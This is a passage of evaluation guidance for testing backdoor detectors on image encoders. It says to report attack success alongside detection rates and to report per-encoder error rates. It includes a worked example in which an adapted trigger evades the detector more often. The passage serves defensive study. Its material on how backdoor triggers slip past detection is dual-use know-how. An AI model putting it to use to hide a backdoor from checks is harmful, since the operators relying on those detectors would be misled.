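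6. **Measure what the evasion costs.** Report the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images next to the detection rate. In the study of fine-tuned weights, one attacker evaded the detector but destroyed the backdoor about half of the time. A weakened attack can still be worse for the operator. Suppose the original trigger works on 99% of images and the detector catches 95% of those, so about 5% of all triggered images succeed. If an adapted trigger works on only 30% but the detector catches just 40% of those, 18% succeed.

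7. **Report every encoder separately.** For each one, give the true positive rate at both thresholds, the false positive rate on the target class and the share of triggered images that succeed despite the detector. With 1,000 working triggered images per encoder, the margin of error for a true positive rate near 90% is about two percentage points. Compare detectors by their worst results, since the attacker chooses the target and the trigger.
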